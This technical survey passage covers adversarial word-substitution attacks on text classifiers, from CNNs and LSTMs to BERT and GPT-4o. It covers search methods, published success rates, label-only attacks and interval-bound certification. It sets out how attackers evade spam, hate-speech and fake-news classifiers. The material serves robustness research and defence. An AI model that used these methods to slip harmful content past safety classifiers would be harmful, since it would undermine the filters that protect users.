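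Lei and colleagues state that the problem is hard even for some convex scores, whose graphs never curve downward. Their proof uses the squared distance between the sum and the target as the score. This score is convex, but solving subset sum requires minimising it, not maximising it. Maximising it is easy, since the attacker only has to compare keeping all the positive numbers with keeping all the negative ones.

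The claim is still correct. Let vᵢ be the number at position i, which is either the original sᵢ or 0, and let W be the number of words. Adding W × Σᵢ vᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ) to the score −(Σᵢ vᵢ − t)² makes the score convex. The added term is zero for every allowed text, so the search is as hard as before.

Finding the worst combination of substitutions is NP-hard when the number of allowed substitutions grows with the length of the text. If that number is small and fixed, checking every combination may be feasible. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for a typical review.

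### Ignoring the interactions

A first-order Taylor approximation makes the problem easy because each word's contribution doesn't depend on the other replacements. If gᵢ is the gradient of the score of c with respect to the word vector at position i, and δᵢ is the change in that vector, the score rises by approximately Σᵢ gᵢ′δᵢ. The attacker finds the alternative with the largest gᵢ′δᵢ for each word, sorts the words by this value and replaces the top k, leaving out any with a negative value. For a 300-word review with 8 alternatives per word, this takes one gradient calculation and 2,400 dot products.

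Sorting finds the best combination for the approximation, but not necessarily for the classifier. As Lei and colleagues point out, the vectors of synonyms may be too far apart for the gradient to predict the effect of even a single replacement. Running the classifier once for each replacement and sorting the measured effects corrects this. If the effects are additive, this finds the exact worst case, so the search is hard because replacements interact.

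When interactions are large, sorting can fail in two ways. It may select several strong replacements that together achieve little more than one of them alone, or it may miss weak replacements that reinforce one another, as in the earlier example of u × v at (0, 0), where both first derivatives are zero.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy search takes some interactions into account, because it measures each new replacement in the text as already changed. It has a guarantee if F is submodular, meaning that a position adds less, or at most the same, when more positions are already available:

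F(P ∪ {i}) − F(P) ≥ F(Q ∪ {i}) − F(Q)

whenever Q contains all of P and i is outside Q. If P is empty and Q contains only position j, this becomes

F({i, j}) ≤ F({i}) + F({j}).

The joint gain is therefore no more than the sum of the separate gains. If each word has one alternative and no replacement lowers the score of c, the interaction in that score is zero or negative. The interaction in the margin has the opposite sign, so under submodularity no pair of replacements does more damage together than the two do separately. The condition must also hold for every pair after any other words have changed.

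Submodularity, like the interaction, depends on whether the score is a probability. Suppose there are two classes, c trails the other by 2, and each of two replacements reduces the gap by 1. The probability of c rises from 0.12 to 0.27 and then to 0.50, so the second replacement adds more than the first even though their effects on the gap are additive. Lei and colleagues state the search problem in terms of probabilities, but their proofs leave out the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities.

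For a submodular F, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible gain, or about 63%. The argument has three steps:

1. Let B be the best gain with k positions, and suppose greedy search has reached a gain of a. Making all k of the best positions available as well would bring the gain to at least B.
2. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least B − a, so at least one of them is worth (B − a)/k or more.
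3. Greedy search therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap at each step. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × B, which is less than B/e.

The guaranteed share is higher for small budgets, at 75% for k = 2 and 68% for k = 4. It applies to the gain over the original text, not to the raw score, and does not ensure that the label changes. For example, if the margin is 2.0 and the best possible gain is 2.5, greedy search with k = 4 may achieve a gain of only 1.71 and leave the label unchanged.

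The guarantee can also help a defender, provided that someone has proved F submodular. If greedy search with k = 4 finds a gain of 1.2, the best gain is at most 1.2/0.684, or about 1.76. If the predicted class leads the only other class by a margin of 2.0, the text is therefore certified against up to four substitutions.

Both uses assume that greedy search calculates F exactly, which requires it to reconsider earlier replacements whenever it adds a position. Most attacks keep earlier replacements fixed to save time, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

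### A pair that greedy search misses

Without submodularity, greedy search can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a text has a margin of 1.0 and the attacker may make two of three replacements, A, B and C.

| Words replaced | Gain for the wrong class | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Greedy search chooses C because it is the only replacement that has any effect alone. Adding either A or B then changes nothing, so the search ends with a margin of 0.8, even though A and B together would have changed the label. The search achieves 13% of the best gain, and would achieve less than 1% if C's gain were only 0.01.

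A small CNN can produce these numbers. Suppose A and B fall in the same two-word window, where a filter's response is 0, and each replacement raises that response by 0.8. The same filter already has a response of 1.0 in another window, so the max-pooled value stays at 1.0 after either replacement alone and rises to 1.6 after both. A final-layer weight of 2.5 turns this rise of 0.6 into a gain of 1.5. C acts on a different filter.

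### Two networks with proofs of submodularity

Lei and colleagues give proofs for two simplified networks. The first is a CNN with one layer of filters, max-pooling and a linear final layer, without softmax or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The theorem also assumes that:

- the filters' windows don't overlap;
- the activation function never decreases;
- the final layer's weights for class c are all zero or positive;
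- no allowed replacement lowers the input to any filter.

The proof covers one-word windows. If the strongest response so far is M, a replacement with response v raises the pooled value by v − M if v > M and leaves it unchanged otherwise. This gain shrinks as M grows, and summing several filters with positive weights preserves the pattern.

The same analysis does not apply to longer windows, although Lei and colleagues write that it does. The CNN in the counterexample can meet every assumption, yet A and B reinforce each other because their effects add up within one window before the maximum is taken.

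The proof also fails when words have several alternatives. Suppose three filters are worth 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 when active. Replacing word 1 activates the first filter, and replacing word 2 activates the second. Word 3 has two alternatives, one that activates both 0.6 filters and one that activates only the 1.0 filter. When only word 3 is available, the best gain is 1.2, and adding word 1 raises it to 1.6. When words 2 and 3 are available, the best gain is 1.6, and adding word 1 raises it to 2.2. Word 1 therefore adds 0.4 to the smaller set but 0.6 to the larger one. The theorem does hold for one-word windows with one alternative per word.

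Real CNNs seldom meet the other conditions either. Their windows usually overlap, and their final-layer weights include both positive and negative values. A replacement seldom raises the input to every filter. If the inputs to 100 filters were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, only about one replacement in 10³⁰ would raise them all.

The second network is a recurrent neural network (RNN), a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no gates. Its memory is a single number h, which it updates at each word by

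new h = φ(w × h + m′v + b),

where v is the word's vector and w, m and b are learned weights. The score of c is a constant times the final h. The theorem assumes that w and this constant are positive and that the activation φ never decreases and is concave, so that it rises ever more slowly. Raising h at one word then pushes later inputs to flatter parts of φ, where other replacements have less effect. Several alternatives cause no difficulty here, because the best one for each word is always the one with the largest m′v.

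Among common activation functions, however, the sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU is convex. An LSTM stores hundreds of numbers rather than one, and its gates multiply the memory, which can make replacements reinforce each other. Neither theorem covers transformers or the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked, which were a CNN with three-word windows and an LSTM with 512 memory units.

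### Changing five words per step

Greedy search needs many runs and tests only one new word at a time. Lei and colleagues propose a gradient-guided version that works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the target class's score with respect to each word vector, and choose the five words with the largest gradients.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of alternatives for these words, including those that leave some of them unchanged.
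3. Keep the best combination and repeat until the target class has a probability of at least 0.7 or the limit on changed words is reached.

This search can find replacements that work only together if the gradient selects all the words involved. It would miss A and B in the counterexample because their window doesn't supply the maximum, so their gradients are zero. Each step can also take a lot of computation. If each word has 15 alternatives, the most allowed, five words have 16⁵ combinations, or just over a million, counting the original words. Filters for meaning and fluency can shorten the lists.

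The experiments covered fake news, spam emails and Yelp reviews. The table shows how often each of the three methods fooled the CNN when they all used the same replacement settings and could change up to 5% or 20% of the words.

| Task | Limit | Linear approximation | Greedy, one word per step | Gradient-guided, five words per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 9.9% | 26.2% | 39.7% |
| News | 20% | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
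| Spam | 5% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Spam | 20% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 5% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 20.7% |
| Yelp | 20% | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

At the 20% limit, the gradient-guided method took about a quarter as long as greedy search. The linear approximation was even faster but much less successful. In one example, it replaced dozens of words in a news article, and the CNN still gave the article a 99.5% probability of being real.

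The lead over greedy search may partly reflect noise rather than interactions between replacements. The CNN kept 5% dropout on during the attack, so its output varied even for an unchanged text. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of one replacement was hard to distinguish from this noise, while five replacements produced a clearer change. Greedy search might have done better on a CNN without dropout.

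Their full attack first rewrites whole sentences and then replaces up to 20% of the words. It lowered the CNN's accuracy from 93.1% to 35.4% on news and from 93.6% to 23.1% on Yelp. Greedy word replacement, though allowed to replace up to 50% of the words, lowered accuracy only to 70.5% and 41.2%. On the LSTM for Yelp, the two attacks lowered accuracy about equally, to 30.0% and 29.2%. Retraining on attacked texts with their correct labels raised accuracy under the full attack by 4.6 to 21.3 percentage points across the six combinations of task and network.

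Some attacks may have changed the meaning of the text. Five people labelled a sample of 60 texts, half of them attacked. Their majority vote was equally accurate on original and attacked texts for spam and Yelp, but for news its accuracy fell from 70% on original texts to 50% on attacked ones, no better than guessing. In the example article, greedy search had changed "senior" to "junior" and the number of attackers from "three" to "twelve".

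### Weaker conditions and later tests

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, replace strict submodularity with a measure of how closely F approaches it. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of

(sum of the separate gains from adding each position in A to P) / (joint gain from adding all of A to P)

over all sets P and A up to a given size. A submodular F has γ = 1, and a smaller γ means that some positions reinforce each other. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain, which is 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. In the counterexample, A and B have separate gains of 0 and a joint gain of 1.5, so γ is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

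One can calculate γ directly for a few chosen replacements. With ten replacements, the 1,024 runs that cover every combination provide the values of F needed, and one can use the same values to measure how far greedy search falls short of the best combination.

Wang and colleagues instead derive lower bounds on γ from a network's gradient and curvature. Their formula for tanh RNNs grows with the square of the budget. If the gradient's entries sum to 1 and are spread evenly over ten words, it gives a lower bound of about 2.7. But γ can't exceed 1, because A may contain a single position, so the formula can't be right in general.

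Their experiments used records of network intrusions and medical visits rather than texts. Forcing an LSTM's weights to be positive, which is meant to make F submodular, reduced accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the intrusion data and 0.3 points on the medical data. It also generally made the classifier easier to attack. However, a full greedy search needed only one change on average to fool the ordinary LSTM on either dataset, so these results are weak evidence about joint effects.

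Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) report that greedy search can certify classifiers of categorical data that satisfy a mild smoothness condition, even though certification is NP-hard in general. How useful such a certificate is depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, the best gain could be two and a half times the gain greedy search finds.

Later that year, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) ran a test on text in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*. They attacked an LSTM that rates Yelp reviews from one to five stars, changing at most six words per review. A full greedy search, which also reconsiders every subset of its earlier changes, succeeded on 97% of reviews with about 24,000 runs per review. The method of Lei and colleagues succeeded on 78% with about 10,000. FEAT, a new method that uses gradients to shortlist words and a bandit procedure to choose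 among them, also succeeded on 97%, with 887 runs.

This reverses the result of Lei and colleagues, whose method had outperformed greedy search. According to Bao and colleagues, that method doesn't test new words in combination with subsets of the words it has already changed, so it needs to change more words and often reaches the budget before it succeeds. Lei and colleagues had allowed up to a fifth of the words to change in their experiments. The 97% result shows that greedy search can succeed on an LSTM that neither theorem covers, but not that F is submodular, since a review may have many damaging combinations and greedy search needs to find only one.

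Some attacks still build combinations one word at a time. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words in order of importance, then restores the less important ones. *BeamAttack* (2023) keeps several partly changed texts at each step, so a replacement that is not the best on its own can stay in the search long enough to be combined with others.

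## Search methods that look for damaging combinations

SEP-Attack and BeamAttack belong to a large family of attacks that try changed texts on the classifier and use the results to decide what to change next. Few of these attacks come with any guarantee, so researchers have to compare them by experiment. One important difference is how often an attack remeasures a replacement's effect after other words have changed, because an attack that never does this can't detect interactions between replacements.

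### How each search treats combinations

Yoo and colleagues implemented the main search methods in one program. Each method scores a changed text as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, stops when the predicted label changes, and may replace each word only once.

Ranked search measures the importance of each word once, in the original text, and then works through the words in order of importance. TextFooler measures importance by deleting the word and recording the change in the score, while other ranked searches replace the word with an unknown-word marker. For each word, the search tries every alternative in the text as changed so far and keeps the most damaging one. An interaction between words can therefore affect which alternative the search picks for a word, but not when it reaches that word.

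PWWS also ranks the words only once. It multiplies the effect of hiding a word by the effect of replacing it with its most damaging substitute, so a word ranks high only if it is important and has a damaging substitute.

Greedy search, by contrast, scores all the remaining replacements again after each change. Beam search of width b keeps the b highest-scoring texts at each step and tries every remaining replacement in each, so greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

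In the earlier counterexample, replacements A and B changed the label together but had no effect alone, so greedy search chose C. A beam of width 2 would keep C and either A or B, then find the damaging pair at the next step. In a 300-word review with 2,400 possible replacements, however, hundreds of other replacements may have small effects. A and B would rank below all of them, so a beam of width 8 would miss the pair.

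The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 changed texts. In each round, it picks pairs of parent texts, favouring those with high scores, and builds a child that takes each word from one parent or the other. It then replaces a random word in the child with that word's most damaging alternative. Because the word is chosen at random, a text can acquire substitution A even when A brings no immediate gain. If one parent contains A and the other contains substitution B, and each word is equally likely to come from either parent, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting both.

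Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) also uses a population of 60 texts. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the population. In every round, it considers all possible replacements in each text before sampling one, so it requires by far the most computation of these methods.

A query is one run of the classifier. The table gives approximate numbers of queries for texts of W words with T = 8 alternatives per word. It assumes that the first four methods succeed with the fourth replacement and the last two run for all 20 rounds.

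| Search | Worst-case growth | 20 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, as in TextFooler | W × T | 52 | 332 |
| Ranked, PWWS | W × T | 212 | 2,732 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 592 | 9,552 |
| Beam, width b = 8 | b × W² × T | 3,616 | 59,616 |
| Genetic | rounds × population × T | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| PSO | rounds × population × W × T | 192,000 | 2,880,000 |

Actual costs are usually much lower, because the searches often succeed early and filters on meaning remove many of the alternatives.

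### A comparison with the same substitutes

New attacks often change the rules for which replacements are allowed, so a higher success rate may come from looser rules rather than a better search. Yoo and colleagues avoided this by giving every search the same substitution set and filters. They set no limit on queries and attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short MR reviews, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI examples.

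In the strictest setting, the substitutes came from counter-fitted word vectors. Each had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a vector similarity to it of at least 0.9. The whole changed text also had to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The table gives BERT's results in this setting.

| Search | Success, Yelp | Queries | Words changed | Success, MR | Queries | Words changed |
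|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% | 17.6% | 12 | 10.1% |
| Ranked, unknown-word marker | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% | 17.8% | 28 | 9.4% |
| Ranked, PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 4.4% | 21.0% | 41 | 7.4% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% | 20.6% | 35 | 7.3% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% | 21.8% | 175 | 7.2% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% | 21.8% | 516 | 8.2% |
| PSO | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% | 21.8% | 2,413 | 8.7% |

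The average query counts include only successful attacks, so the averages for stronger searches include texts on which weaker searches failed. The percentages of words changed cover only texts on which every method succeeded.

On Yelp, PSO succeeded on 77 more reviews than greedy search but used 25 times as many queries per success. On the short MR reviews, the difference was only six texts out of 500. The genetic algorithm was a poor choice overall. It used more queries than beam search of width 8 in 11 of the 15 combinations of classifier, task and substitution set, but had a higher success rate in only one.

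On Yelp, ranked search used most of its queries to rank the words. Ranking words by the size of the gradient gave the same 33.2% success rate with only 55 queries. This method doesn't require a separate run for each word, but it does require access to the classifier's weights. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked search when texts are long or time is limited, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

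### What the gaps say about interactions

Differences in success between the searches don't measure interactions directly. Suppose that replacements had additive effects on the margin, that an attacker could change any number of words, and that ranked, greedy and beam search all skipped unhelpful replacements. Each search would eventually put the most damaging alternative at every position. They would all succeed on the same texts, and the order of replacement would affect only how many words they changed.

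The whole text must stay similar enough to the original, so each replacement uses up part of the allowed difference. Ranked search can waste that allowance on important words that have only weak substitutes. It could therefore trail greedy search by 6.3 points on Yelp even without any interactions between replacements.

The 7.7-point gap between greedy search and PSO is better evidence of interactions, because greedy search already chooses the replacement with the largest measured effect at each step. If all replacements reduced similarity equally and had additive effects, no other search could do better. In practice, they reduce similarity by different amounts, so one strong replacement may use up as much of the allowed similarity loss as two weaker ones that do more damage in total. Part of this gap could therefore also come from the similarity filter.

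A direct test would apply the earlier comparison of observed and predicted margins to the texts on which PSO succeeded and greedy search failed.

The gap also depends on the classifier. On the LSTM, greedy search succeeded on 53.0% of Yelp reviews and PSO on 54.9%, a difference of only 1.9 points with the same substitutes and filters. Word replacements may interact more strongly in BERT, or BERT may need more of them, which would give a better search more opportunities.

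A small gap does not show that interactions are rare. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the attack problem may be approximately submodular for transformers, which would give greedy search a performance guarantee. But the gap on MR could be small because there was little to search. Greedy search tries every allowed replacement in its first step, yet it needed only 35 queries on average. The reviews it successfully attacked therefore had at most about 35 allowed replacements on average, far fewer than the 160 in the earlier 20-word example. PSO may also have missed some of the damaging combinations that greedy search missed.

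### The substitutes matter more than the search

Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with substitutes from WordNet and HowNet. For BERT on Yelp, changing the source of the substitutes had a much larger effect than changing the search method.

| Source of substitutes | Random order | Ranked | Greedy | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 29.9% | 33.2% | 39.5% | 47.2% |
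| WordNet | 53.9% | 55.3% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| HowNet | 72.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with word-vector neighbours and on 93.2% with HowNet substitutes. Even replacing words in random order succeeded more often with HowNet substitutes than PSO did with word-vector neighbours. Because HowNet offered a larger choice of substitutes, greedy search also needed to change fewer words, on average 2.5% compared with 3.4% with word vectors, although the averages cover different texts.

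The filters also differed between the three settings. Yoo and colleagues did not require WordNet or HowNet substitutes to have word vectors similar to those of the original words, because they assumed that words from a curated dictionary would be similar enough. For WordNet, they measured whole-text similarity with a sentence encoder instead of BERTScore. Some of the additional successes may therefore come from replacements that changed the meaning.

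### How often an attack needs several words

Attacks that can change several words often succeed by changing only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* counts these cases for TextFooler, BAE and CLARE attacks on BERT. BAE and CLARE, unlike TextFooler, use a language model to propose words and can also insert new ones. The table gives each attack's success rate and the share of its successes that changed a single word.

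| Attack | Success, news topics | One word changed | Success, MR | One word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

About half to two thirds of the successful attacks on the short MR reviews needed to change only one word. On the news texts, which average 43 words, most successful attacks changed two or more. Across four tasks and two classifiers, TextFooler's success rate fell by an average of 38.3 percentage points when only single-word changes counted.

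These shares can overstate how often an attack needs several changes, because it may change more words than necessary. On Yelp reviews where every method fooled the classifier, ranked search changed twice as many words as beam search, so about half of its replacements were unnecessary. On MR, greedy search changed 7.3% of the words, or between one and two words in a 20-word review. These averages exclude the harder texts on which only some methods succeeded.

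The same study measures how often a single substituted word can change a text's predicted label if it need not be a synonym. For each of about 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary, it records the share of texts whose label changes when that word replaces one of the words in the text. Of these words, 95% could change the label of at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the MR reviews. The most damaging 0.1% could change the label of at least 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews.

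An attack based on the 50 most damaging words changed one word per text and succeeded on 82.7% of news texts and 93.5% of MR reviews. Human judges thought 87% of the changed news texts and 93% of the changed reviews kept their original label. The attack filters its results for fluency and similarity in meaning, but the new word doesn't have to come from a substitution set, so these results don't show that changing one word to a near-synonym is usually enough.

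Yang and colleagues exhaustively checked short reviews using substitutes from HowNet. Among the reviews on which BERT failed with up to four replacements, about 70% required replacing at least two words together. This figure is more direct than an attack's own count because it can't include unnecessary replacements.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Many online services return a label without probabilities. A replacement that lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.1 then looks the same to an attacker as one that has no effect, which makes it harder to build a combination step by step.

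In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) search for a group of words that keeps the prediction from changing. They keep the words in the group and randomly hide others. If the label stays the same in at least 85% of cases, they treat the group as a "pivot set" and replace its words with neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" was.

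The search saves queries by building the group greedily, one word at a time, so it can miss a pair of substitutions that has a visible effect only in combination. The table gives its results with a limit of 100 queries per text. "Zero-shot" means a language model classifies the text from an instruction, without further training for the task.

| Classifier | Success, MR | Words changed | Success, Yelp | Words changed |
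|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 44.1% | 6.4% | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, zero-shot | 62.2% | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.6% |

The best of seven older attacks succeeded on 41.3% of MR reviews for BERT and 30.0% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Liang and colleagues attribute their attack's advantage to interactions between words and write that changing a single word is often not enough. But the shares of words changed suggest that most of their successful attacks changed only one word. MR reviews average 18 words in their data, so one word is about 5.6% of a review. Yelp reviews average 133 words, so 1% of a review is little more than one word.

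Replacing the pivot set with a random set of words lowered the success rate against an LSTM from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Choosing the right words therefore helped, but the test doesn't show whether choosing them as a group was better than ranking them separately.

Liang and colleagues checked meaning for BERT on Yelp with automatic measures of similarity and grammar. In one MR review containing "hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot set was "hard" and "resist", and they note that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If so, a different label may be correct for the new text.

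Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that label-only attacks can rule out good combinations by fixing one replacement before moving to the next. Their method first replaces random words until the label changes, then restores some of the original words. Next, it proposes a random new alternative at a position that is still changed, and accepts it with a probability based on the text's quality and on which positions have previously helped change the label. A word can change again later, so an early choice doesn't limit the rest of the search.

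The search still covers only some of the possible combinations, because it uses only the positions that already differ from the original text when it begins. It keeps a separate count for each position, so it does not record which pairs of positions work well together. Guo and colleagues report better results than older label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

### An evolutionary attack from 2026

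*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) returns to genetic search with GAversary, an attack that uses the classifier's scores. GAversary picks a random word, uses the four words on each side to estimate which word vectors would fit in its place, and replaces it with the most damaging of the words nearest to those vectors. The table compares GAversary with BAE.

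| Classifier and task | Accuracy before | Under BAE | Under GAversary | Words changed, BAE | Words changed, GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| LSTM, MR | 77.9% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 20.4% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
| BERT, AG-News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

GAversary succeeded on about 77% of the MR reviews and 23% of the AG-News articles that BERT had labelled correctly. It averaged 133 queries per text on MR, about twice as many as BAE.

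The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because GAversary places no limits on part of speech or similarity in meaning and so can choose replacements that other attacks would reject. When similarity was measured afterwards, GAversary's texts were on average only slightly less similar to the originals than BAE's, but the published examples include ungrammatical changes such as replacing "the" with "per". Singh and colleagues did not ask people whether the original labels were still correct for the altered texts.

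The number of words GAversary changed is also weak evidence of how many it needed to change. On MR, it changed about four words per review, but every text in its starting population already contains up to five replacements. The search stops at the first success and doesn't try to restore the original words, so the classifier might have misclassified some of these reviews after a single change.

### Current language models as classifiers

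Large language models seem much harder to fool with simple changes of wording. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested zero-shot GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In these tests, PromptAttack, an older method that combines typos, synonym replacement and paraphrasing, succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts the models had classified correctly, and on none in seven of the ten tests.

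Two methods in which a language model freely rewrites the text, using feedback from failed attempts, succeeded on 25% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model and task. These methods can restructure whole sentences, and Sultana and colleagues don't report how many words changed, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well joint substitutions work.

The rates probably also include some texts whose correct label had changed. A language model judged whether each new text was similar enough to the original. Sultana and colleagues inspected the results themselves and found that some hateful and toxic messages had become less aggressive. Spam messages had often lost their links or phone numbers, and some fake news stories contained new invented details.

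PromptAttack follows fixed instructions and doesn't adapt its changes to each text, so its near-zero success rate doesn't show that these models withstand every combination of synonyms. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this lack of adaptation matters. The study tested attacks on Jev, a commercial model that answers a question about a text with a probability, an option or a level on a scale. A single proposed change to characters, words or sentences reversed only 0.8% of a sample of Jev's correct decisions.

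Searching for synonym replacements was more effective. With up to 256 queries per question, a greedy search that targeted the most important words reversed 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. Successful attacks needed a median of 109 queries. Random variation can't explain the result, since only 0.17% of Jev's answers were wrong when Hu and colleagues resent the unchanged questions. The main results count reversed decisions, not replaced words, so they don't show how many failures required replacing several words together.

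Hu and colleagues counted only texts whose correct answer had stayed the same. Language models reviewed all 822 texts produced by the synonym search and accepted 571 (69%). Human judges in the single-word study also judged that 69% of TextFooler's successful changes on MR preserved the label. Success rates from attacks without such a review may therefore be considerably too high.

The same synonym replacements reversed between 3.2% and 10.4% of correct decisions on eight open models. Hu and colleagues searched for these replacements only on Jev, so a separate search on each model would probably find more.

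## Certifying every combination with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can certify a text without trying every allowed version. It computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network that hold for every allowed version. The derivative-based bounds of Bouri and colleagues stop at a CNN's filters or an LSTM's last cell, whereas IBP bounds the class scores too.

### One pass for all the texts

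Jia and colleagues apply IBP to word substitutions as follows:

1. For each position, take the vectors of the original word and all its alternatives, and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. In a linear layer, find the lowest output by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit. Do the reverse for the highest output.
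3. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, apply the function to both limits.
4. Subtract the highest possible score of any rival class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. If the result is positive, no allowed text changes the label.

The bounds for each word hold regardless of the other words, so interactions between substitutions need no separate calculation. A 300-word review with 8 alternatives per word has about 10²⁸⁶ versions. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them all by looking up 2,700 word vectors and making a single pass through the network, with a lower and an upper bound in place of each value.

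For example, suppose the text is "great film", and the allowed replacements are "good" for "great" and "movie" for "film". The invented word vectors are (3, 1) for "great", (2, 2) for "good", (1, 2) for "film" and (2, 1) for "movie". Write (a, b) for the first word's vector and (c, d) for the second's. The network calculates

h₁ = ReLU(a + b + c − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(d − a + 1),
positive score = 2h₁ and negative score = h₁ + h₂.

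In the box, a lies between 2 and 3, and b, c and d lie between 1 and 2. The lowest h₁ is 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the highest is 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5. For h₂, a has a negative weight, so the lowest input is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the highest is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

| Value | great film | good film | great movie | good movie | IBP limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
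| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive score | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Negative score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Margin | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 to 8 |

All four texts have a margin of at least 2, but IBP's lower bound on the margin is 4 − 6 = −2, so IBP does not certify the text.

### Why the limits are too wide

Part of the gap arises because IBP treats values as independent when they are not. The lowest positive score requires h₁ = 2 and the highest negative score requires h₁ = 5, but h₁ cannot have both values for the same text. Calculating the margin as a single linear function, 2h₁ − (h₁ + h₂) = h₁ − h₂, removes this conflict. Its lower limit is 2 − 1 = 1, which certifies the text.

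The rest of the gap arises because the box contains vectors that match no word. The lower limit of h₁ is calculated with (2, 1) as the first word's vector, which belongs to neither "great" nor "good". For both real words, a + b equals 4. If we calculate a + b for each word before taking the limits, the lowest h₁ rises to 3 and the lowest margin to 2, the true worst case. The convex hull of the vectors, which Dong and colleagues use for adversarial training, is smaller than the box but also contains points that match no word.

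Attention has the same problem. An attention weight is highest when its own raw score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. If two words have raw scores between 0 and 1, each weight can reach 0.73. IBP therefore allows the two weights to total 1.46, although attention weights always sum to 1.

These errors can grow from layer to layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. A box with sides parallel to the axes has to expand to contain its rotated copy, so its width grows by 20% per step. After 20 steps, any real difference between two inputs has shrunk to less than 4% of its original size, but the box is 38 times as wide. More replaceable words also make the limits looser, because each word's box can add its own impossible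 vectors.

Xie and Alanwar also measured how loose IBP bounds are in small recurrent networks. For tiny changes in the word vectors, they divided the largest loss of margin that IBP allows by the largest loss that the gradient predicts. The ratio ranged from 508 to 178,000 in three types of normally trained network, and was about 2 after training with IBP bounds.

### Training for narrow limits

Jia and colleagues obtained useful certificates by including the limits in the training goal. They minimised

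(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where the worst-case loss comes from the IBP limits and κ sets its weight. At first they shrank each box towards the original word's vector, then gradually expanded it to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the CNN's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points.

They also passed each word's vector through a learned layer before taking the limits. This layer can arrange the vectors to fit more closely into a box, much as adding a and b did in the example. Without the layer, or with the box placed before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews set aside for tuning.

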